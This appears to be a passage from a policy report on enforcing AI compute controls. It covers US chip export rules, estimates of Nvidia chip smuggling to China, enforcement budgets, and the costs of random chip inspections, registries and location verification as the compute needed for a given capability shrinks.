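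A year's lag may still be too short. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), of the research organisation RAND, found from the scores of over 5,000 open models that the model size needed for a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri also broke past disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns into steps and measured the compute an AI would need for each. Ten Nvidia V100s, old chips that together sell second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would cover even the highest estimates for every campaign. Puri assumed that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough for the work, and concedes that this is not fully proven.

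The most useful finding for the dispute over surveillance is that every ordinary, lawful use Puri measured, such as transcribing calls, predicting protein structures and filtering spam, needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. A compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop these lawful uses.

### Two trends moving apart

Training a frontier model takes more compute every year, while matching any fixed ability takes less. Suppose frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch reports, and the compute needed for a fixed ability falls threefold a year, the slowest of Barnett's estimates. After three years, a frontier run would need 125 times as much compute as today's, and matching today's frontier would need a 27th as much, a difference of more than 3,000-fold. The same data can therefore support both the claim that AI is becoming concentrated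 and the claim that it is spreading uncontrollably.

It follows that the number of people a rule has to reach depends mainly on which of the two trends the rule is tied to. These are orders of magnitude only:

| What the rule restricts | Who has to obey it | Rough number |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs | Developers using 100,000 or more chips, and the companies they rent from | Tens |
| Publishing the weights of leading models | Developers close behind the frontier, many of them Chinese | Tens |
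| Training a model to match one from a year ago | Anyone who can rent about 1,000 H100s for a few months | Thousands |
| Distilling a closed model | Every customer, though a few companies can screen them | Millions |
| Running a small published model | Anyone with a good gaming computer | Millions |

The third row is based on Kimi K2.5. Training it would take 1,000 H100s about nine weeks at full speed, or half a year at a third of that speed. The world's AI chips could form 20,000 clusters of that size, but the five big owners hold most of the chips, and Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. The second row lists few names, but restrictions on them would still be hard to enforce because Washington can't order Moonshot to keep its weights private.

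Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter essay, objects that rules of the first kind are cheap to enforce because they don't contain capabilities, which smaller firms soon match with less compute. The objection is good if the worry is misuse, but much weaker if the worry is a system more capable than any that exists.

Better measurements could change the numbers in some of these rows. The first would grow from tens towards thousands if followers began matching the frontier on secret tests within weeks, using a small fraction of the compute and none of a stronger model's outputs. Comparing existing models can't show whether this is happening, because nobody outside the companies knows what the followers trained on. A developer could answer much of this question by training two models with the same compute, one of them on a stronger model's answers, and publishing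 the difference. If the difference were large, cutting off distillation might keep the third row in the hundreds for some years.

The last row is missing a figure for how long a dangerous skill takes to reach a home computer. Epoch based its estimate for gaming cards on general tests, and AISI ran its hacking tests on large models. Somebody could measure the lag by running AISI's 70 tasks every few months on the best model that fits on one card. A ban on publishing weights would have a good deal of time to work if the lag were three years, but very little if it were one.

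## What enforcing the chip export controls has cost and achieved

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This is the longest-running large restriction on AI, so it offers the best evidence on whether enforcement gets more expensive as the technology spreads. The evidence is messy because the government kept changing the rules and some of the officials in charge may not have wanted to enforce them.

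### Four years of changing rules

The earliest American controls covered particular companies, such as Huawei from 2019, and the machines that make chips. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for any chip above certain performance limits, and a year later it tightened the limits and applied them more widely. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within them. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the department required licences for them in April 2025. The department relented in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

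Officials loosened the controls in other ways. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (Miller Chevalier, 2026) also describes how the Commerce Department published and then paused the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their subsidiaries. In December 2025 Nvidia won permission to sell China the H200, a chip about as powerful as the H100s that earlier rules had kept out, and the chair of the House China panel demanded an explanation (Roy, 2025, *Nvidia H200 Chip Decision Subject of House China Panel Inquiry*). In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that no H200s had yet gone to China (Office of Senator Chris Coons,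 2026, *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports*).

On 16 November 2026 the department tightened the controls again. Since 2009 it had held that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company could legally use chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. One H100 rates about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

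The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in those countries will pass chips on. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must now investigate who owns their customers.

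The controls have therefore spread from one country to several, and from selling chips to renting them, much as critics of restriction predicted. But every party the November rule added is a company, and the rental limit does not apply to small customers. The limit is also fixed, so it will restrict less as training takes less compute. At full speed, 760 H100s could do a final training run the size of Kimi K2.5's in about twelve weeks. If the compute needed for the same result falls threefold a year, a customer could achieve it in the same time with about 250 H100s a year from now.

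### How many chips got through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

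Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. For the export-side estimate, its researchers added up the smuggling cases that prosecutors or journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted this total because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some chips may never have arrived. They then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases, assuming that about a quarter of cases are discovered. They based that share partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and doubling it would halve the estimate. This method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

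On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 they assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. They added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports and got a median of about 700,000 chips. They then averaged the two simulations to get the published figure, which narrowed its range, so the range probably understates the uncertainty.

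The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch's figure for the same year is 169,000. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch copied much of its seller model from CNAS. The estimates differ more on computing power, with Epoch at 159,000 H100-equivalents and CNAS at 103,000, because Epoch thinks more of the chips were recent models.

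Customs records are a more independent check. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At list prices of $18,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent, which fit most of the alleged cases, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. This supports the view that smuggling is large, but the records can't establish the total because they cover only one route and probably include some of the alleged cases. Part of the gap may also come from customs errors and differences in how the two countries classify goods.

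#### A few very large schemes

Sorting Epoch's twelve cases by size shows how concentrated the known smuggling is:

| Size of alleged scheme | Cases | Chips | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips or more | 3 | 140,000 | 88% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 6 | 18,000 | 11% |
| Under 1,000 | 3 | 470 | 0.3% |

The smallest case involved a student with six chips. In the largest, prosecutors allege that employees of Super Micro, an American server maker, diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that the Justice Department charged three men in March 2026. The indictment explicitly says that $510 million worth of the chips reached China, but not that the rest did.

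The second largest allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that runs data centres. Journalists found that its Malaysian sites seemed to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. The Justice Department has opened a criminal inquiry, but nobody has proved that the chips went to China. In a much smaller case, a Texas company called Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to Newsio.

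If known cases are typical, the authorities could stop most smuggling by catching a few large schemes, without looking for individuals with a handful of chips. But large schemes may be overrepresented among known cases, because they leave more evidence and attract more reporters. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 sellers of banned chips on Chinese marketplaces, and The New York Times found nearly 100. Many sold a few dozen or a few hundred chips at a time. Some may have been reselling chips from the large schemes.

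### What the government has spent

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, to $191 million. About 60% of the increase came in 2022 and 2023, and the bureau spent most of that on enforcing controls against Russia and on a new office that protects American communications networks. Very little of the increase therefore reflects the spread of AI chips.

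The number of enforcement posts rose from 171 to 247. Checks on foreign buyers rose 46%, from 1,033 in 2013 to 1,509 in 2023, while licence applications rose 53%. There were about four checks for every hundred applications in both years. The checks cover all controlled goods, from firearms to aircraft parts.

The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for $303 million for fiscal year 2026, mainly to hire 193 more agents (*Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026*, 2025). Its field agents then averaged 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security. Congress provided $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee. The bureau then asked for $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*. The 2026 and 2027 figures for the bureau's enforcement unit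 come from testimony by the bureau's head, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*.

| Fiscal year | Enforcement budget | Enforcement posts | Officers overseas | World AI compute, end of year | Budget per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $86 million | 247 | 12 (mid-2025) | 6 million | $14 |
| 2026 | $122 million | 299 | 25 | 52 million | $2.30 |
| 2027 (requested) | $301 million | 669 | 65 | 135 million | $2.20 |

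The last two columns are rough estimates. They are based on the world total of 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch's figures imply for the end of 2025, and assume that compute grew 3.3-fold a year before then and will keep growing at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year. The budget also covers all other controlled exports. Still, spending per unit of compute fell about sixfold in two years, and even the 147% increase requested for 2027 would not quite keep up with the growth in compute.

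Growth in compute overstates growth in the number of chips to inspect, because newer chips are more powerful. By Epoch's figures, the average smuggled chip rose from 0.9 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 1.7 in 2025. If the same were true of all chips, the world's stock of chips would have grown about 1.8-fold in 2025, while its compute grew 3.3-fold. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) implies that the whole bureau's budget stayed at $191 million that year, so its spending per chip would have fallen by almost half.

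Spending also fell relative to the value of the trade. Nvidia's sales of data-centre products rose from about $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to about $190 billion in the year to January 2026. The bureau's whole budget rose from $163 million in fiscal 2022 to $191 million in fiscal 2025, so it fell from about $11 to about $1 for every $1,000 of these sales.

A falling ratio does not prove that enforcement was getting cheaper, because the government never set a maximum acceptable level of violations. Kessler says the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", though agency heads usually want bigger agencies. A tenfold increase would bring the unit's budget to $1.2 billion, about 0.6% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the year to January 2026. Paying for far more agents would be easy, but hiring and training them would take years.

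Smuggling rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The world's compute grew by about 4 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 14 million in 2025, so smuggled chips made up slightly under 4% of the increase in both years. The bureau kept the smuggled share about level on a nearly flat budget while the amount tripled. A government that wants to keep its lead over China may find that acceptable. It would be a failure under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, because 660,000 H100-equivalents would fill about 41,000 such clusters.

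### Fines, lost sales and paperwork

Kessler told Congress that export penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but 2024 was an unusually low year. The bureau had fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in April 2023 and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE $1.19 billion in 2018. Because one large settlement can determine a year's total, the rise is weak evidence of a change in how many violations occurred or how many the bureau detected.

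Kessler singled out three recent settlements, none of which concerned AI chips. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over chipmaking equipment, Cadence $95 million over chip-design software, and Bosch $36 million over microelectronics and car software. All three are established companies with assets to lose, whereas chip smugglers often work through small firms that may have nothing left to seize by the time anyone investigates.

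Lutnick argues that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The bureau says each agent has brought in an average of $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012, and the 290 agents it wants would cost about half a million dollars each. But the ZTE penalties raise that average, and new agents would presumably take on less lucrative cases. Revenue is also a poor goal for an enforcement agency, because a rule everyone obeys brings in no fines.

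Companies bear much larger costs than the government. When the department restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use, and lost another $2.5 billion in sales that quarter. The charge alone was about fifty times the enforcement unit's annual budget. But lost sales depend on how much foreign customers want the chips, and would be large even if nobody tried to smuggle one.

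Paperwork is more closely tied to the spread of AI capabilities. Each new country under the rules brings more customers whose ownership somebody has to check, and the November rule gave some companies 90 days to start checking. There seems to be no public total for what this costs. Delays add to the cost. Miller Chevalier reports that licensing slowed on average in 2025 and early 2026, amid staff turnover and a government shutdown.

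### What smuggled chips sell for

If smuggling were easy, smuggled chips would cost about the same as legal ones elsewhere. Epoch puts the usual resale price at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In two cases where it gives both prices, chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million and chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million.

Chinese buyers may have paid $6 billion to $16 billion above list price over two years, which is large compared with the cost of enforcement. This estimate is based on 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be worth perhaps $12 billion to $16 billion at list price.

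Legal chips could cost even more per unit of computing power. China spent $18 billion on H20s, which bought about 220,000 H100-equivalents at roughly $82,000 each. At twice the list price, the newer chips in the Super Micro case would have cost about $36,000 per H100-equivalent. A buyer who only wanted raw computing power would have paid less than half as much for smuggled chips, which are legal to sell in China. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because its fast memory makes it better at running models than its raw speed suggests. The controls therefore made compute much more expensive in China, but weakening the legal chips also made smuggling more attractive.

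The price also allows a rough test of deterrence, using Polinsky and Shavell's method of comparing the offender's gain with the sanction. A smuggler who resells chips at 1.5 to 2 times the list price gains up to 50% to 100% of their value. The maximum civil fine is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. For a big shipment, the fine alone would deter smugglers only if the authorities caught and fined 25% to 50% of them. Epoch's central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, and the bureau does not fine everyone it catches. Prison terms of up to 20 years should strengthen deterrence, but only for people American courts can reach.

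China still cannot replace the restricted chips at scale. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest in the world. It is hard to say how much of the gap the chip controls caused, because controls on chipmaking machines and memory matter too, and Chinese factories were already behind in 2022.

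### Cases that stalled inside the government

In *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (CBS News, 3 December 2026), Boswell and Vincent report insiders' claims that dozens of Commerce Department probes into alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025. The insiders also say investigators became so frustrated with interference by Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," a former official said (quoted in Political Wire, *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling*, 2026). Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false" (Raw Story, *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling*, 2026).

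The New York Times had described one such case in November, in a report quoted at length in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Commerce investigators had spent months on Megaspeed when Nvidia's general counsel emailed them about it and mentioned that Kessler had given permission. Some officials thought Kessler's contact with Nvidia broke government procedure and might taint the case. The government then moved the case to the Justice Department, possibly to protect it, so the transfer is not clear evidence that anyone meant to stop the investigation.

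*Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Treasury, War and State departments and the US Trade Representative had for months supported putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to buy American technology. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) reports that senators prepared to compel Lutnick to appear. The evidence so far consists of anonymous allegations and a denial, and his testimony may change that.

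If the allegations are true, officials lacked the will to enforce the controls. Investigators already had the leads, and their superiors could have let them continue at almost no extra cost. The government could also have blacklisted a company that four of its parts wanted to blacklist, again at almost no extra cost. Congress also chose to give the bureau less money than it asked for. None of these problems gets harder to solve as more people acquire chips.

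The failure weakens one part of the case for chokepoints. Regulating a few giant suppliers costs little, but they can get a cabinet secretary's attention more easily than small dealers can. Because Nvidia makes most of the chips that matter, it is the easiest company to regulate but also one of the hardest to confront.

Other problems do arise as chips spread. The government extended its licensing rules to five countries because chips were moving through them, and to remote access because companies could rent chips they couldn't buy. Smugglers can move to a sixth country, and the bureau then needs officers there too. Officials also have more chips to trace each year. Epoch points out that discovering a smuggler is easier than intercepting a shipment. An arrest can reveal years of past deliveries without recovering any of the chips.

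The load of twenty-three cases per agent could mean that violations are multiplying, or only that Congress funded too few agents. The tripling of smuggling in 2025 is just as ambiguous. More and better chips were available to smuggle that year, but the H20 restriction also increased demand for smuggled chips, and the alleged interference took place the same year. The total doesn't show how much each contributed.

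### Data that would settle it

The bureau could start by publishing how many hours its agents spend on AI chip cases and how many chips each case involves. GAO found that the bureau has no long-term workforce plan and could not show how it calculates how many staff it needs. If agents uncovered fewer chips per year of work over time, and the typical scheme got smaller, enforcement would be getting more expensive in the way we would expect as AI capabilities spread. If agents kept finding schemes of 10,000 chips or more, the main problem would be a lack of staff and political support.

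A better estimate of the detection rate would help even more, because much of the uncertainty about how many chips have been smuggled comes from not knowing that rate. Inspectors could visit a random sample of buyers in the five newly licensed countries and count how many no longer have their chips. Repeating this each year, with the same effort per visit, would show whether violations were becoming more common. Visits prompted by tips can't show this, because they cover only buyers somebody already suspects.

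Black-market prices would be easy to collect every quarter. If the premium fell while the rules stayed the same, smuggling would be getting easier, unless Chinese demand had fallen or Chinese companies had started making good substitutes. Analysts would have to compare the premium with the price of renting chips abroad, which the November rule should raise.

That rule is also a useful experiment. If the customs gap between Malaysia and China shrinks in 2027 and no similar gap opens elsewhere, a few more licences and officers will have produced a lasting reduction in smuggling. If gaps open in countries that need no licence, the government will have to keep extending the rule to keep smuggling from rising again. Epoch's researchers can check which happens with their existing method.

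## How inspection costs grow as fewer chips are needed

Agents who investigate chip smuggling follow leads, so each new scheme gives them more work. Inspectors can instead check chips at random, without leads. A forbidden training run uses many chips at once, and they only have to pick one of them to find it. As long as a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips, a few hundred checks make discovery very likely. But the fewer chips such a project needs, the more checks inspectors have to make, and the number could eventually be more than anyone can carry out.

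### Checking chips by lottery

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how governments could use random checks to enforce rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model DeepMind announced in 2022.) Each data-centre chip would run special firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. At random moments the firmware would pause the chip, save a copy of the model weights held in its memory, and record a short fingerprint of the copy.

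The developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and the weights at intermediate stages. An inspector who found a fingerprint of model weights on a chip would ask the developer which run it came from, and the two would verify that the recorded run would have produced those weights. The design lets them do this without revealing the developer's model or data. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards so inspectors could draw from a complete list.

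Chips could send in their logs over the internet, which might deter most companies. It would not stop a determined state, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide, so inspectors would examine a random sample by hand, in the data centre or at a neutral site. They would match the serial number, read the log and look for tampering. A missing chip, or a fingerprint that matched no declared run, would expose the violator.

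### How many checks it takes

Suppose there are M registered chips in the world and a forbidden project uses m of them. One randomly chosen chip misses the project with probability 1 − m/M. If inspectors check n chips, the probability that all of them miss is about

(1 − m/M)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nm/M)

To have a 95% chance of catching the project, inspectors need this to be 5%. The natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, so

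n ≈ 3M/m

As a share of all chips, that is 3/m. This share depends much less on the chosen probability than on m. The 3 becomes 6.9 for a 99.9% chance of discovery, and 0.22 if a 20% chance is enough to deter the violator.

When m is very small the approximation overstates the work, because inspectors would not check the same chip twice. The exact share is then 1 − 0.05^(1/m). With 20 million chips, roughly the number of H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the checks look like this:

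| Chips the project needs | Share of all chips to check | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 590,000 |
| 16 | 17% | 3.4 million |
| 8 | 31% | 6.2 million |
| 1 | 95% | 19 million |

The rows for 16 and 8 chips correspond to the limits on unmonitored chips in MIRI's draft treaty and on its book's website.

The world's stock of chips, M, also grows. If it grows 2.5-fold a year while the number of chips the project needs, m, falls threefold a year, the number of checks grows 7.5-fold a year. After three years there are 312 million chips, the project needs about 3,700 of them, and inspectors must make about 253,000 checks instead of 600. That is over 400 times as many checks, but they still cover less than 0.1% of all chips.

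If a rule instead targets the frontier, and the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, then m grows faster than M and the 600 checks fall to 75 after three years. Shavit also concludes that inspectors need more and more samples to enforce a rule about a fixed capability but few to catch runs near the frontier.

Using half as many chips for twice as long barely helps a violator hide, because inspectors then have twice as long to find one of the chips. Detection depends on total chip-time, so one can convert any run into the number of chips it would occupy for a full year.

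Kimi K2.5, the open model that scored slightly higher than Grok 4 at a fraction of its compute, gives a less comfortable example than the 100,000-chip project. At full speed its final training run would take about 65,000 H100-days, or 178 chips for a year. To catch a secret run of that size, inspectors would have to check about 330,000 chips a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, which makes 330 inspectors. For comparison, the IAEA had about 280 in 2021. On the same growth assumptions, matching that result would call for 2,500 inspectors a year from now, 18,000 in two years and 114,000 in three. (A real run would be less efficient and take more chip-time, so it would be easier to catch, perhaps by a factor of two or three.)

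Recruiting and training 114,000 inspectors in three years would probably be harder than paying for them. The IAEA's safeguards budget of around €150 million a year comes to about €540,000 per inspector, including laboratories and travel. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, a check would cost some €540, or no more than about 2% of the price of an H100. The 114,000 inspectors would cost about €60 billion a year, but they would oversee 312 million H100-equivalents, at about €200 each. The cost is also capped, since inspectors can't do more than check every chip. Total enforcement cost would therefore rise steeply but remain a small share of the industry's value.

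### When a check proves less than it should

The formula assumes that checking any chip used in the project reveals the project. If a check works only with probability q, inspectors need to sample 3M/(qm) chips, so a method that works half the time requires twice as many checks. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and inspectors look back over a month. A chip would then hold a relevant fingerprint about 95% of the time, so inspectors would need only about 5% more checks.

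An inspection method that always fails against a particular trick is much worse than one that sometimes fails. If a state learns to forge logs without leaving traces, q is zero for all its chips, and extra checks waste money.

Exemptions create a similar gap. Scientists use the same chips to model the climate, and firmware can't easily distinguish this work from training a neural network, so Shavit expects that some chips would have to run without the logging. If 10% of 20 million chips were exempt, a project needing 3,700 chips would use less than 0.2% of the exempt stock. Inspectors could still oversee the exempt chips in other ways, such as by limiting how many an owner may connect.

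Honest owners will also fail some checks. If one check in a thousand raised a false alarm, 600 checks would probably produce none, while 253,000 would produce about 250. Each would need investigators, lawyers and perhaps diplomats. If most alarms were false, governments that distrust each other would find it hard to treat an alarm as proof.

Inspectors also have to sample chips from all companies together. If they audited one company at a time, a government could make ten companies each contribute a few chips to a shared project, and no single audit would be likely to find it. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one stock, as the formula does. A random sample from that stock is scattered over thousands of sites. Inspectors could save on travel by checking many chips at each site, but neighbouring chips usually work on the same job, so the second check at a site would add much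 less information than the first.

m may not fall smoothly. Another jump as large as the one the transformer brought would multiply the required checks by about seven, perhaps before inspectors learned of it. A regulator would need spare inspectors in advance, or a rule that placed all large data centres under continuous monitoring as soon as such a discovery appeared.

Scher and colleagues do not rely on a lottery at first, for much the same reasons. They would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, because they doubt that anything less could show what the chips are doing. Devices built into the chips would later replace some of this access and let owners run more permitted work with fewer visits. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* also favours inspectors who work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, and argues that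 simple methods would make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide. Resident inspectors are affordable while the relevant data centres number in the dozens or hundreds, but they would be a very expensive way to watch a rack of 16 chips.

### Chips on nobody's list

A lottery among registered chips cannot catch a project that uses only unregistered ones. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China. These chips have many owners, but together they could supply six projects of 100,000 chips today and about 180 projects of 3,700 chips in three years. A violator who could choose would always use unregistered chips, so beyond a certain point extra checks on registered ones only protect against careless violators.

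Random checks are much better at discovering that chips have gone missing. Suppose sellers had entered every chip in a registry, and 660,000 of 20 million had since disappeared from their recorded locations. Inspectors checking random entries would need about 90 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. For the same chance of detecting a single scheme that had taken 1,000 chips, they would need about 60,000. Inspectors wouldn't learn where a missing chip went, but they could identify its last recorded owner and ask for an explanation.

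That requires a registry set up before the chips go missing. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that makers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips that governments might not be able to locate, let alone fit with new firmware. Old chips matter less as newer ones outperform them, unless m falls so fast that the old ones become more useful to a violator.

The most detailed current plan for a registry is Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to slow AI development together. Scott Alexander describes its rules in the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would register and submit to inspection, and buyers would need permission to resell. Either government could eventually halt the chips remotely. Alexander compares the scheme to the rules for addictive medicines such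 as Xanax, and guesses that it would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of regulatory annoyance among American industries.

Some of this is already in force, though few people outside the industry noticed. Alexander notes that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chip makers to verify the identity of their customers and their customers' customers, as part of its plan to sell certain chips to China.

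### Asking every chip where it is

A registry goes out of date unless somebody keeps checking it, and inspecting each chip in person is expensive, so engineers have worked on having the chips report their location. Satellite positioning works poorly because its signals are easy to fake and often do not reach inside data centres. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes an alternative that uses trusted "landmark" servers around the world. A landmark sends the chip a message, the chip answers, and the landmark measures the delay.

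No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that answers within one millisecond must therefore be within 150 kilometres of the landmark, since the signal has to travel there and back. Its owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. A chip in Shanghai could pass for one in Malaysia only if somebody extracted the secret key it uses to sign its answers and put the key in a machine in Malaysia.

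Estimates of the cost of verifying chip locations differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up. Fewer than 500 landmark servers would give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". CSET would also have an independent organisation run the servers, because a chip maker has a commercial interest in not finding its own customers at fault.

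In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that his team had simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This strongly supports using pings first, but the simulations depend on assumptions about how smugglers behave, and nobody has yet observed how real smugglers respond. CSET still wants physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

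Because a ping costs almost nothing, the authorities can check every chip instead of a sample. The cost of confirming where chips are therefore hardly depends on m, which is the best answer to the concern that tracking must become more expensive as dangerous projects shrink. The expensive part is following up on chips that don't respond. If 1% of 20 million chips were offline or broken at any time, inspectors would have 200,000 unresponsive chips to investigate, and a smuggled chip would look like the rest of them.

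Pings also don't show what a chip is doing, so a secret training run in an approved data centre would pass every location check. Location verification helps keep the registry accurate, but inspectors would still need logs or visits to detect forbidden runs on registered chips.

Nvidia has the nearest thing to a large trial. On 30 November 2026 it said that it would require neoclouds outside the United States, the newer companies that rent out GPUs, to run its free Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company presented this as a way to combat smuggling and diversion. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and response times, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Those GPUs provide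 well under 1% of the world's AI compute.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and that CSET puts the accuracy of location verification methods at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Hong Kong from neighboring Shenzhen, or one warehouse from another in the same city. Nvidia is also checking its own customers, which is the conflict of interest CSET warned about. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a new compliance chief will answer to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board.

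### What the law would require

The US Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require makers to secure advanced chips sold abroad with a mechanism that can show whether somebody has diverted them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company statements, and pings. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not comment.

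Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the bill on 3 December 2026, along with other bills on chip sales (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, quoting Politico). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the other two chip bills would restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres. Congress had not yet passed the package.

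The Chip Security Act doesn't require the random checks that sampling depends on. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March calls only for "periodic" audits. The formula gives a 95% chance of discovery only if violators can't predict the checks. With a month's warning, a company could bring borrowed chips back to the right building or move a forbidden project out of it. The bill would also let the Commerce Department choose a mechanism other than inspection and would give it up to a year to impose one.

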